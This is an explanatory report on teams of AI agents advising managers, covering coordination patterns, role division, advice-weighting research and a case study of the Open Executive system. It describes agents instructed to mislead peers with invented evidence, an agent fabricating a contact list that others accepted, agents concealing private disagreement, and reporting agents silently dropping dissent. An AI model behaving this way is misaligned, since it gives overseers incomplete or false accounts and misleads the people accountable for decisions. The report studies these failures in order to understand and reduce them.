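# Teams of AI agents as advisers to managers: coordination, division of roles and influence on human judgement

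## How several AI agents advise one manager

Organisations have begun to use several AI agents to prepare decisions for one human manager. The agents might compare suppliers, sift job applications or build the case for an investment. The manager reads the result, decides, and is accountable for the outcome. Two fields of research are relevant, but they have developed mostly separately. Computer scientists study how agents divide work and how good their joint answer is. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how advice affects the person who receives it. This section draws on both fields to examine how the way agents work together and present their answer can influence a manager's judgement without anyone having planned it.

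### Agents, panels and teams

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It has instructions, usually tools and often a role. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into four parts: the model that reasons, a set of permitted actions (such as a web search or a database query), a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far. After each action, the agent adds the action and its result to its history and chooses again, unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops.

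*Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as multiple instances of a language model that run with separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by ordinary code. Five advisers on a manager's screen can therefore be one model started five times with different instructions, which is one reason their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

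Here, a panel means several AI advisers that answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. A team means several agents that exchange messages or divide the work before any advice reaches the manager. Agents can lead one another into mistakes in a team but not in a panel.

Either arrangement may end in a reporting agent, which combines the others' work and presents the result to the manager. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which deals with AI systems that judge a case from more than one kind of data, points out that a single merged recommendation hides whether the assessments behind it agreed. By inference, the same should hold for a merged recommendation from several agents. A manager who reads "we recommend candidate A" cannot tell whether the agents were unanimous or split three to two.

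### Four ways to coordinate

In the simplest pattern, agents work on the same question in parallel. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, gives the example of a financial firm that sends one stock to four agents at once. One reads the financial statements, one studies price patterns, one follows news and social media, and one reviews environmental and governance reports. The system then combines their results into a recommendation for a portfolio manager. Until that last step, the agents form a panel of specialists. The guide advises against this pattern when there is no agreed way to resolve contradictory results. This matters in practice because somebody or something has to decide what the manager sees when the four disagree.

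In a chain, each agent builds on the output of the one before, in an order the designer fixes in advance. Microsoft's guide gives the example of a law firm's contract software: one agent picks a template, the next adapts the clauses to the negotiated terms, another checks the draft against regulations, and the last rates the risks. If the first agent picks the wrong template, the other three will work on the wrong contract, even if they do their own tasks well. The guide warns against chains where nothing stops later steps from working on faulty early output.

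In a hub design, one agent splits the task, hands the parts to other agents, and merges their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this as the starting point for most uses. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that hub designs and designs that route each task to a suitable worker are the most common among deployed systems on one development platform. Some hubs revise their plans during the task. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager agent that breaks the job into steps, assigns them to specialist agents, reviews progress after each round, and makes a new plan if they are stuck. The human developer still chooses the participating agents and sets limits, such as the maximum number of rounds.

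The hub is usually also the reporting agent, so everything the manager learns passes through it. Anthropic says that after several handoffs, critical details are "often lost or summarized away". But a hub can also catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents working in isolation amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents with a central coordinator. A manager may well get a more accurate answer from a hub but know less about how it was produced.

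Debate is the pattern most like a meeting. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested a strict version in which two agents first answer independently and then criticise each other's answers. Looser versions put everyone in one conversation. In Microsoft's example, a city parks department has three agents argue over a proposed park, one for community needs, one for the environment and one for the budget, while a fourth agent decides who speaks next. A parks employee takes part in the conversation and revises the proposal along the way, so the agents' arguments reach the employee before the answer is settled.

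Real systems mix these patterns, and adding agents does not always improve the answer. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents performed anywhere from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that splits easily into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

### Three ways to divide roles

Coordination determines who receives whose work, but a designer must also decide how the agents differ. To illustrate the main options, suppose a company's sales director is choosing between two finalists for regional sales manager.

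The designer could divide the roles by business function. A finance agent would work out what each candidate costs, a personnel agent would compare their records as managers, and a sales agent would look at their results with customers. Microsoft (2025) describes a general version in which agents representing different departments discuss a business proposal, while another agent moderates and brings in a human when needed. Open Executive, a deployed adviser, also has eight specialists, but the user sees only one adviser.

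The roles could also follow the stages of the work, as in the law firm's chain. One agent would extract facts from the two applications, another would check them against references, and a third would write the comparison. No agent would then represent a department's interests. But the agent that extracts the facts would have influence that is easy to overlook, because whatever it leaves out never reaches the others.

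The remaining option is to assign stances, so that one agent argues for the first candidate, another argues for the second, and a sceptic looks for weaknesses in both arguments. The study of single and multiple agents mentioned above included a design of this sort, which sent the full question to a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver. But naming a role does not ensure that the agent will perform it. Anthropic warns that an agent told only to check whether output is good, without further criteria, will approve whatever it gets.

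### How researchers measure the effect of advice

Most experiments on advice use a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, makes a judgement alone, receives advice from one or more advisers, and then decides again. Researchers compare the two judgements to measure how much the advice changed each person's judgement.

For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice:

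weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Suppose a sales director would offer a salary of 60,000, an adviser suggests 70,000, and the director settles on 64,000. The weight is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.4. Zero means the director ignored the advice, and one means the director adopted it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. On the whole people give advice too little weight, since averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy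 and a weight of about 0.5 would often be sensible.

Other studies adapt the weight-of-advice measure. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked yes-or-no questions, so they recorded whether people switched sides and how their confidence changed. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, showed each participant four opinions at once and measured how much closer the participant moved to the average of those opinions. They divided the reduction in distance by the sum of the distances before and after. A person who moves exactly halfway scores 0.33 on that scale but 0.5 on the weight of advice, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

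These experiments measure how far advice moves people from a first judgement, but a busy manager often reads the agents' report before forming one. People who have committed themselves to an answer tend to hold on to it, so the experiments may understate how much a report influences a manager who has not yet formed a view, although this too is an inference.

### Evidence, agreement and framing

Advisers can influence a person in three ways. They can supply evidence, as when an agent finds that one candidate's impressive sales came almost entirely from a single client, which the director had not known. They can exert social pressure by agreeing with one another. If four agents out of five favour the same candidate, the director may feel awkward about overruling them. They can also frame the decision by choosing which measures, options and comparisons to present, in what order and with what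 emphasis. For example, an accurate ranking of the finalists by total revenue may favour the candidate with the larger territory, while an equally accurate ranking by growth may favour the other.

Agreement among the agents is hard to classify because it can influence a person in two ways. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses social psychology's distinction between informational and normative conformity. Informational conformity means accepting what others say "as evidence about reality", so that the group's agreement counts as a sign that it is right. Normative conformity means going along with others to meet their expectations and fit in, or to avoid the discomfort of standing apart.

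The psychologist Solomon Asch describes the best-known demonstration of conformity in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine young men sat together and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave the same wrong answer. The remaining man, who answered near the end, had to choose between what he saw and what the group said. The 123 participants tested this way accepted the majority's wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 rounds, whereas people answering alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

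The group failed to shift almost two thirds of the answers, and about a quarter of the participants never yielded. The result also held up when Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern. They found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers.

Asch then varied the number of opponents. One had little effect, with participants erring on 3.6% of rounds. Two raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, after which larger majorities added little. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, participants erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. A dissenter did not have to be right to reduce errors, since even one who was further from the truth than the majority cut them to 9%.

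Asch found both kinds of conformity when he interviewed the participants afterwards. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. The behaviour looked the same from outside, and everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. This suggests that managers who are asked whether the agents influenced them may also underestimate the influence.

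In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) had 60 people play an assistant physician who saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, from humans or from AI. Each piece of information was right two times in three, so better accuracy could not explain any extra weight people gave to human diagnoses. People treated AI and human diagnoses as about equally good evidence, but the normative pull of AI, meaning the social pressure to agree with it, was clearly weaker. In the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, 354 people saw identical opinions under either the names of AI services or ordinary human names, and conformed somewhat more to the AI. The two results are compatible if people follow AI mainly because they think it is right. Neither study tested managers or used agents that converse with participants,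 so a team of conversing agents could still put social pressure on a manager.

If managers do follow agents mainly for informational reasons, it matters a great deal whether the agents' agreement deserves their trust. Song and colleagues point out that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge, whereas anyone can set up many agents on the same data.

### What counts as unintended influence

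Unintended influence here means a shift in the manager's judgement that comes from the number of agents, their presentation or their arbitrary leans, rather than from better reasons. A lean is an agent's tendency to favour one of several defensible options. The hiring example suggests a test. The director could be given the same facts about the two finalists, but from one agent instead of five, in reverse order, or with a ranking by growth instead of revenue. If the director then picks the other candidate, something other than the reasons influenced the choice. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the developer may have chosen five agents for thoroughness and revenue because it was the first column in the spreadsheet.

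Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, so it does not include a manager who changes a plan because an agent found a real flaw in it. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, some by doctors and some by laypeople. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was correct, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

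The first situation made up 21% of all cases and the second 13%. This works out to roughly 14 cases in every 100 that people lost by refusing good advice, and fewer than 3 that they lost by accepting bad advice. A safeguard that only made managers more suspicious of AI would therefore have done harm in these tasks. However, the participants had a single AI adviser, so the ratio may not hold for a manager who faces five agreeing agents. Asch's participants hardly yielded to one opponent but gave way to three, which is a reason to expect a different balance when several agents agree.

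## Open Executive, an adviser with eight hidden specialists

Open Executive is a hub system in which the user interacts only with the reporting agent. Sente Labs released it in August 2026 as open-source software, which anyone can download, run and change. On the code-sharing site GitHub, SenteLabsAI's *OpenExecutive* describes the system as "a single coherent executive persona backed by 8 specialist Claude agents". *SenteLabsAI/OpenExecutive* (Downes, 2026) repeats the widely reported story that its developers built it after a chief executive fired them to replace them with AI.

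Blanco (2026), in *CEO despidió developers*, gives a fuller account based on the repository. The eight specialists cover strategy, finance, people, legal matters, operations, marketing, product and board communication, and all answer in the same voice. Blanco's example of a user is the founder of a three-person start-up who cannot afford a head of strategy. Such a founder probably has few colleagues to check the advice with, so how the system presents it matters more than it would in a large firm.

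A paid service, also called Open Executive, appears to be a later version of the same project. Its website advertises nine specialists and "one clear recommendation".

To see where the hidden choices are, suppose a company sells booking software to 1,000 hair salons for 50 a month each, and each salon costs 10 a month to serve. A rival has just launched at 40, and the founder asks Open Executive whether to match it. The company and the specialists' answers are invented, but the steps follow Blanco's description of the August version.

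### Before the specialists answer

An earlier conversation may shape the answer before the founder types anything. After each reply, a background process saves decisions and advice to a database, and the next session opens with a summary of the system's earlier recommendations. Suppose that in spring the system advised against discounts until the company had repaid a bank loan. If the process saved only "avoid discounts", the new session starts out biased against the price cut, even if the company repaid the loan in July. The founder may then mistake a repeat of the spring advice for confirmation of it.

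The question then goes to an orchestrator, a copy of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which decides which specialists to call. It might call only finance and marketing, since the question is about price. The product specialist could have suggested keeping the full version at 50 and adding a cheaper basic version for salons that care most about price. If the orchestrator never calls that specialist, this option may not come up, and the founder will compare only the other two. The choice of specialists is probably the hardest hidden choice to notice, because a well-argued comparison of two options gives no sign that a third is missing.

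Each specialist draws on two collections of text. The developers loaded one in advance with general business knowledge of the kind taught on an MBA course. The other holds the company's own documents, such as its financial model, strategy papers or investor pitch slides. The general material is stored in a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. A search finds the passages closest to the question, and the specialist reads both.

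The passages closest in subject to a question may still be one-sided or out of date. The pitch slides may well contain the company's most direct statements about pricing and competitors, but their purpose was to persuade investors that the company would grow quickly. A marketing specialist that retrieves them will be relying on sales material. The financial model may be less promotional but six months out of date. The founder knows about these problems but can't correct for them without knowing which passages the specialists read.

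The specialists' instructions are also likely to influence which measure each one uses. Open Executive's finance specialist covers financial modelling, fundraising, cash flow and the profit on each customer, while its marketing specialist covers market entry, brand and the press. In a similar system, jazzmind's *AI-Native Coach Platform*, a plain text document sets out each adviser's expertise, methodology and communication style.

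### When finance and marketing disagree

Suppose both specialists accept the same forecast. If the company keeps its price at 50, the number of customers will fall steadily to 900 over the year. If it cuts the price to 40, the number will rise steadily to 1,200. Counting profit as revenue minus the cost of serving customers, the two options compare as follows:

| | Keep the price at 50 | Cut it to 40 |
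|---|---|---|
| Customers at the end of the year | 900 | 1,200 |
| Profit over the year | 456,000 | 396,000 |
| Monthly profit at the end of the year | 36,000 | 36,000 |

The finance specialist recommends keeping the price because a cut would reduce the year's profit by 60,000. The marketing specialist recommends the cut because it would leave the company with 300 more customers. Neither has made a mistake. By December the company would earn the same each month either way, so the founder has to decide whether 300 extra customers are worth 60,000. A founder who hopes to sell the company in two years might decide differently from one who needs the cash for salaries.

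According to Blanco, the orchestrator now combines the specialists' replies into one coherent answer and never shows the user the internal architecture. Blanco describes no vote between specialists and no rule that the answer must mention a minority view, so the model probably settles each conflict as it writes. It could side with finance and report only the profit figures, side with marketing and report only the customers, or propose a price of 45, which neither specialist recommended or costed. It could also tell the founder that the choice depends on how much the extra customers are worth. All of these answers would read as coherent, but only the last would leave the decision to the founder, who is accountable for it.

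If a system lets its specialists read one another's drafts, the conflict may disappear even before the merge, because one of them may concede.

Whatever the merge leaves out may also be missing from later conversations. Blanco's description suggests that the background process takes its notes from the merged answer. If so, marketing's objection never enters the system's memory. If the founder asked six months later why customers were leaving, the session would open with the advice to keep the price at 50 but without marketing's warning.

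### From advice to approval

The paid service acts as well as advises, which adds another hidden choice. It sends a brief each morning and can write emails from the manager's account. The manager picks one of three settings. In "careful" the system asks before it does anything, in "balanced" it handles routine matters alone, and in "hands-off" it does everything and reports afterwards. The makers recommend "careful" or "balanced" while a company is setting up the system.

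In an example on Open Executive's website, the system asks under the heading "Needs you" whether to send a new price list to 40 customers. The manager can click "Approve" or "Skip". Someone or something has already set the new prices, so the manager decides only whether the list goes out. A busy manager could approve it in a second without ever having considered the prices, and the decision would still formally count as made by a human.

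The service does log every step and the reason for it, which would help a manager reconstruct how the price list came about. But the reason for a step doesn't include the arguments against it, and people tend to open a log after something has gone wrong, when the list has already been sent.

### Products that keep the advisers apart

Other products show the user more of this process. Verdikt's *AI Personas*, a help page for an advice service, describes a panel of named advisers. When the user submits a dilemma, an AI classifier assigns it to one of nine categories, such as financial, legal or people, and picks three matching advisers. Customers on the premium plan can have five. A financial question might go to "The Comptroller", "The Founder" and a specialist in the user's industry.

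Verdikt's most important feature for the founder is that users can swap any adviser before the session starts, so they can correct the kind of routing choice that Open Executive makes out of sight. The founder of the booking company could notice that nobody on the panel knows about products and bring in someone who does, but would have to drop another adviser because the panel stays at three. The founder would also have to realise that product knowledge is relevant, and a founder who realises that may not need the panel to suggest a basic version.

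SiliconANGLE's *Swa launches multi-agent generative AI orchestration solution for enterprise businesses* (2026) describes a tool from Swa Technology that lets companies compare the outputs of models from several makers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Verdikt instead varies the adviser's role. If advisers in different roles disagree about the price cut, the founder learns that the answer depends on whether profit or growth comes first. If two makers' models disagree when given the same question and documents, some of the difference comes from the models' own biases or from chance, so the founder has reason to trust each of them a little less.

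Open Executive's eight specialists differ in role and specialist reading but, as the repository describes them, all are Claude agents. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes what a second agent with the same model and information gives as "a second opinion drawn from the same well". Jozefiak compared five agents that had different perspectives with five identical ones on 4,130 forecasts. The varied group's members did reach different views, and the group scored slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.0225 against 0.0275. But a constant forecast did as well as either group. This is one blogger's experiment and it did not involve business advice, but it suggests that specialists can disagree without knowing anything useful.

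The paid version of Open Executive lets users switch between models from different makers, even mid-chat. The founder could ask a second model the same question about the price. This is a rough substitute for a side-by-side display, but it is flawed if the second model can read the first one's advice in the chat or in the system's memory.

### One voice or several

A single combined answer has advantages, even though it hides some choices. Specialists who answer separately can give conflicting advice. Marketing might plan a campaign around the lower price while finance budgets for the higher one, and a good merge would catch this. A combined answer can also be shorter. Eight specialists who write 400 words each produce 3,200 words, which is a lot for a question about one price, and a founder who has to skim them will probably give most attention to whichever comes first. It is also easier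 to follow up, because the founder can ask "what if the rival goes down to 35?" without working out whom to ask, and on the paid service can carry the same conversation from Slack to email.

A single adviser may also put less pressure on the manager than several separate ones. In Asch's experiments, larger majorities influenced people more. If this carries over to AI advisers, which is an inference, a founder may find it easier to reject one recommendation than five matching ones on the same screen.

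Open Executive gives up part of that advantage by advertising on its website that nine specialists "work behind each answer". In the August version, the orchestrator chose which specialists to call. If the paid service still works that way, nine is the number available, and the answer about the price might rest on only one or two of them without the founder being able to tell. Bailey and colleagues found that a favourable description of an adviser adds weight to the advice. "Nine specialists" is that sort of description, so a founder could easily give one agent's view the weight of a committee's.

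The other drawback is the loss of dissent that the founder could have used. At a price of 40, the company needs 1,200 customers by December to match the monthly profit it would make at 50. With only 1,100, it would earn 33,000 a month instead of 36,000. A founder who talks to salon owners every week may have a better idea than any of the agents of whether 200 more would sign up, but can only apply that knowledge if the answer includes the fact that the case for the cut depends on those 200 customers.

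The founder could ask for the case against the recommendation, but would first have to suspect that there is one worth hearing. The model may also compose a new argument instead of passing on what the marketing specialist originally wrote. For the follow-up to work properly, the system would have to keep the specialists' separate answers and let the user open them.

A single adviser on the screen could convey all of this by saying: "Keep the price at 50, which should earn you about 60,000 more this year. Marketing disagrees, because matching the rival would leave you with about 300 more customers. That forecast assumes 200 new salons sign up. I did not consult the product specialist." In a few seconds, the founder could read the recommendation, the main objection, the assumption to check and the gap in the advice. The founder would still depend on the orchestrator to report the disagreement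 fairly. The August version is open source, so a company with a developer available could change the orchestrator's instructions to require answers in this form.

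## How a team of agents settles on the answer it reports

In Open Executive, a disagreement among the specialists probably lasts until the orchestrator writes its reply. Agents that exchange messages may agree much earlier, either because they have searched thoroughly or because they all adopted the first idea suggested.

Suppose a furniture retailer asks five agents where to open its next shop, and the first message in their shared chat compares rents in Leeds and Bristol. The other agents correct the figures, add local taxes and work out what happens if rents rise. The team ends up with a thorough comparison of rents, but no agent has looked at where the retailer's online customers live or whether a third city would be better.

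### Stuck in one line of reasoning

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call this kind of trap an "idea basin", in which a system settles into one line of reasoning and stays there. The researchers, at Northeastern and Stanford universities, propose a field called Agent Management Science, the study of how to organise and oversee agents so that they achieve specific goals. They test whether ideas from decades of research on human organisations hold for agents.

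In one test, the researchers compared three ways of organising agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. All the agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that now has a successor. Independent agents solved 8 of the problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a "phased organization" solved 18 (78%).

In the phased organisation, agents first explore alternative approaches instead of refining the first one that looks workable. A team joins when an approach produces a promising answer to check. The phases are ordered this way because agents that collaborate from the start tend to converge on the same idea too soon, while agents that work alone can't influence one another but have no colleague to find errors in a proof.

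The gap between 8 problems and 18 is large, but the team of four and the phased organisation differ by only five problems, so a rerun on other problems could easily give a different margin. An organisation with more stages probably also uses more computing, which may explain some of the gain. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) addresses this by also comparing its teams with a single agent that has roughly the same computing budget.

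Lattimer and colleagues report that groupthink applies to agents as well. In human groups, it means agreeing before properly examining the alternatives, often because members want to avoid conflict. Agents have no friendships to protect, so the cause must be partly different. Each message becomes part of the text the next agent works from, and language models tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. In the retailer's chat, the first message about rent makes a second one more likely.

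A false statement can spread in the same way. *Why we need a machine sociology #4* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes a report by AI Digest, which runs groups of agents on shared goals. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours.

Isolating the agents from one another would have solved only part of the problem. In a gaming contest, AI Digest's agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied those choices and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had landed on. An agent can evidently get stuck on its own, and a message from outside sometimes gets it unstuck.

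Designers of mathematical agents have therefore tried to control what information the agents receive and when. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026) includes the instructions for a lead agent in charge of up to 64 others. The lead agent must start with a varied set of approaches and must not tell most agents which approach is currently favoured. It keeps a register of approaches, grouped by the idea behind them "not by superficial wording". If too many agents are pursuing one idea, it reassigns some of them to others.

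*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system that widens its search only when its main line of work stalls. Explorer agents then propose other strategies. Another agent ranks the proposals and turns only the most viable into new lines of work, while a "Counterexample Hunter" looks for cases that would show a claim to be false.

The register of approaches looks like the easiest of these devices to use for business advice. Five agents discussing the shop decision might all be talking about cost, but in different terms: rent, overheads, margins, break-even points and property costs. A register that grouped their approaches by idea would show that nobody was working on demand, and the lead agent could reassign two of them.

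### Matching the team to the task

In an environment named ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues also compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task, and choosing it gained up to 13 percentage points. This fits contingency theory in management research, which holds that no structure is best for every kind of work. Kim and colleagues found that the better choice between a team and a single agent also depended on the task.

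*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compared three arrangements of agents on one exercise in economic theory. An agent working alone was the fastest to reach a deep, coherent result and explained it most clearly. A pair, with one agent proving claims and the other trying to disprove them, was the most reliable on individual claims and caught three false ones. A structured team covered the problem most broadly. The paper recommends using a team to map the problem, then single agents to work out the parts, then a hostile checker to approve every claim.

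The retailer might use a team to list the cities and the considerations, one agent to write the case for each city, and a checker to go through the figures. Two separate teams, one for Leeds and one for Bristol, would prevent an early preference for Leeds from biasing the work on Bristol. But the teams might then measure demand differently, and somebody would have to reconcile the results.

The structure also affects where agents look. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security weaknesses in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the research, reports that with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, since replaced by newer models, the coordinated agents found 266 weaknesses and independent agents found 21, but the coordinated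 group produced about four times as much text and searched a wider area.

Within the same core folders, the two methods needed about the same amount of text per weakness, but only 12 weaknesses turned up in both searches. Coordination mostly changed what the agents examined, so the number of agents on a job is a poor guide to how much of the question they have covered.

### Misleading peers and the reporting agent

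However the agents organise their search, one of them usually has to turn the results into an answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reporting agent does this when some of its peers are wrong.

The reporting agent received a question, a set of possible answers and the opinions of five peers in random order. Each opinion contained an answer and, in the basic version, a one-sentence reason. Honest peers tried to solve the problem, while misleading peers had secret instructions to argue convincingly for one particular wrong answer, even if that meant making up evidence. Every question had a known right answer, so the researchers could count how often the reporting agent chose it.

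Some questions came from a difficult exam with ten options per question. Others asked about a short passage describing two people, and tested whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one version the passage contained the answer, and in the other the correct response was that nobody could tell. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and for o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It covers exam questions on business, health and miscellaneous subjects, and passages about race and ethnicity.

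| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, exam | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | GPT-4o, passage leaves it open | o4-mini, passage leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 58 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 56 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 49 | 79 | 88 | 88 | 67 |
| 4 | 39 | 60 | 83 | 47 | 55 |
| 5 | 28 | 52 | 72 | 24 | 28 |

GPT-4o scored 53% on the exam questions without peers and 59% with five honest peers. It scored 56% when two of the five were misleading, but 49% when three were, so consulting peers improved its score only while most of them were honest. Smaller models' scores fell further. With five misleading peers, Google's Gemma3 12B copied them almost every time and scored below 1%, although random guessing among the ten options would have given 10%.

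Extra reasoning seems to protect a reporting agent from misleading peers when it has evidence to reason from. When the passage contained the answer, o4-mini resisted five misleading peers much better than GPT-4o did, at 72% against 52%. When the passage left the question open, o4-mini did hardly better than GPT-4o against five peers and clearly worse against three. A confident majority can still persuade a reasoning agent to report a conclusion when the answer is "we don't know". The retailer's question about Leeds and Bristol may well be one that the evidence leaves open.

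One weakness of the design is that the instructions told the reporting agent to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and did not ask it to work out its own answer first. An agent that sides with five unanimous peers is partly following instructions, so the lowest scores probably exaggerate how easily a model abandons an answer it would get right alone. But they may be a fair guide to real products, in which a designer tells the reporting agent to combine the specialists' answers. Asking the agent to record its own answer before it reads the others would be an easy change to test.

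Ko and colleagues next varied the ability of the misleading peers. The reporting agent saw no names or titles, so a peer's ability could show only in the quality of its argument. In one set of trials, the reporting agent was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, and three of its five peers were misleading. It scored 75% on the passage questions when those three also ran on Qwen2.5 7B, 70% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, and 67% when they ran on GPT-4o.

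On other tasks, the larger Qwen model was more persuasive than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the small Qwen model had to decide whether a request required an outside tool, its accuracy was 46% with misleading peers of its own size, 33% when the misleading peers were GPT-4o, and 28% when they were the larger Qwen. Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments from their own family more persuasive, perhaps because the style is similar. If a company builds its whole team on one maker's models, the reporting agent might therefore be unusually easily persuaded by the specialists.

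More capable peers are right more often, so giving weight to a well-made argument is usually sensible. But these peers also argue well when they are wrong. In one example, four peers gave the small Qwen model the right answer, but it followed a single peer, running on the larger Qwen model, that argued for a wrong answer.

The length of a misleading argument also had an effect. The researchers kept one misleading peer among the five and lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The small Qwen model lost 3 to 4 percentage points on the passage questions. The larger one lost about 10 points where the passage contained the answer, and almost nothing where it did not. The one-sentence version had lowered the larger model's score by only 2 or 3 points on the same questions. The three paragraphs also contained more invented evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much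 of the effect is due to length alone. In practice, longer arguments usually do contain more evidence. If the finance agent sends the retailer's reporting agent three paragraphs and the personnel agent sends a sentence, finance has an advantage unrelated to the shop. A common word limit would remove most of that advantage.

Rhetoric had the smallest and least consistent effect. Ko and colleagues had three misleading peers claim to be experienced experts, set out a structured logical case or appeal to emotion, and compared each style with neutral wording. None of the styles made the small Qwen model do consistently worse, and it sometimes did slightly better. For the larger model, claims of expertise and structured logic lowered accuracy in every group of exam subjects. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on passages that left the answer open, but none had any effect when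 the passage made the answer clear.

The finding on expertise may be relevant to products that give each adviser a persona. Telling an agent it is a seasoned finance chief resembles this experiment's instruction to stress experience and authority. It may make the agent's advice more persuasive to the reporting agent without making the advice any better, though the experiment did not test business roles.

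### Agreement without argument

The peers in these trials always gave a reason, but *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) found that models conform even to answers given without reasons. The researchers adapted Asch's experiment for models that can read images. A model saw, for example, a reference colour and two candidates, along with a list of answers that other participants had supposedly given. The models answered correctly without the list. The researchers then showed them up to ten wrong answers.

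With most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the list of wrong answers grew, and some models ended up agreeing with the group almost every time. With a few large models, the probability levelled off after three or four wrong answers, much as it did with Asch's participants. Conformity fell markedly when only a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and almost disappeared when half were.

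Bellina and colleagues also found that task difficulty affected conformity more than the model's confidence did. The closer the two colours were, the more the model followed the group, and high confidence in the right answer did not consistently prevent this. Most models conformed more when their answers were public than when they were private, which in people would be a sign of normative conformity. Models also followed group members labelled as scientists or judges more than those labelled as children or chatbots. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5 32B, which newer models have since replaced.

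Groups of agents can agree unanimously even when there is no correct answer. In an experiment that PsyPost described in August 2026, each of 50 agents started with one of two random letters as its "opinion". The agents then saw a list of everyone's current opinions and chose again, about ten times each. They had no instruction to conform. With GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, all 50 ended up with the same letter.

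A group of agents may also settle on something its members would not choose alone. Researchers at City St George's, a university in London, had groups of agents converge on one of two words. For one pair of words, agents running on Meta's Llama model individually preferred the first, but groups of six or more moved to the second. The shift did not appear in smaller groups. Applying this to business recommendations is an inference from a very simple task, but if it holds, a company can't find out what a team tends to recommend by testing its agents one at a time.

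*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private beliefs, put them in a group conversation and compared what they said with their assigned beliefs. Agents running on eight different models went along with the apparent view of the group. Removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered conformity by only 3 percentage points on average, and removing an instruction to fit in lowered it by 14. Much of the conformity remained when the agents had only their own belief and the conversation to go on.

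In these groups, 80% of the agents privately opposed the view under discussion. When the researchers asked them in private how many opposed it, the agents underestimated the share by 14 to 38 points. A manager who read the full transcript would also have been misled, because the objections never appeared in it. Transcripts are useful for tracing where an idea came from, but asking each agent separately before the discussion starts gives better evidence of where the agents stood.

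### When nobody can check the answer

The strongest result for teamwork comes from mathematics, where a checker can show that a proof fails. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* found that teams gain most when correct reasoning is "sufficiently demonstrable to guide the team". An agent with the right proof can convince the others step by step, but one that correctly predicts how a new shop in Leeds will perform may have no way to show it is right until the shop has been open for two years.

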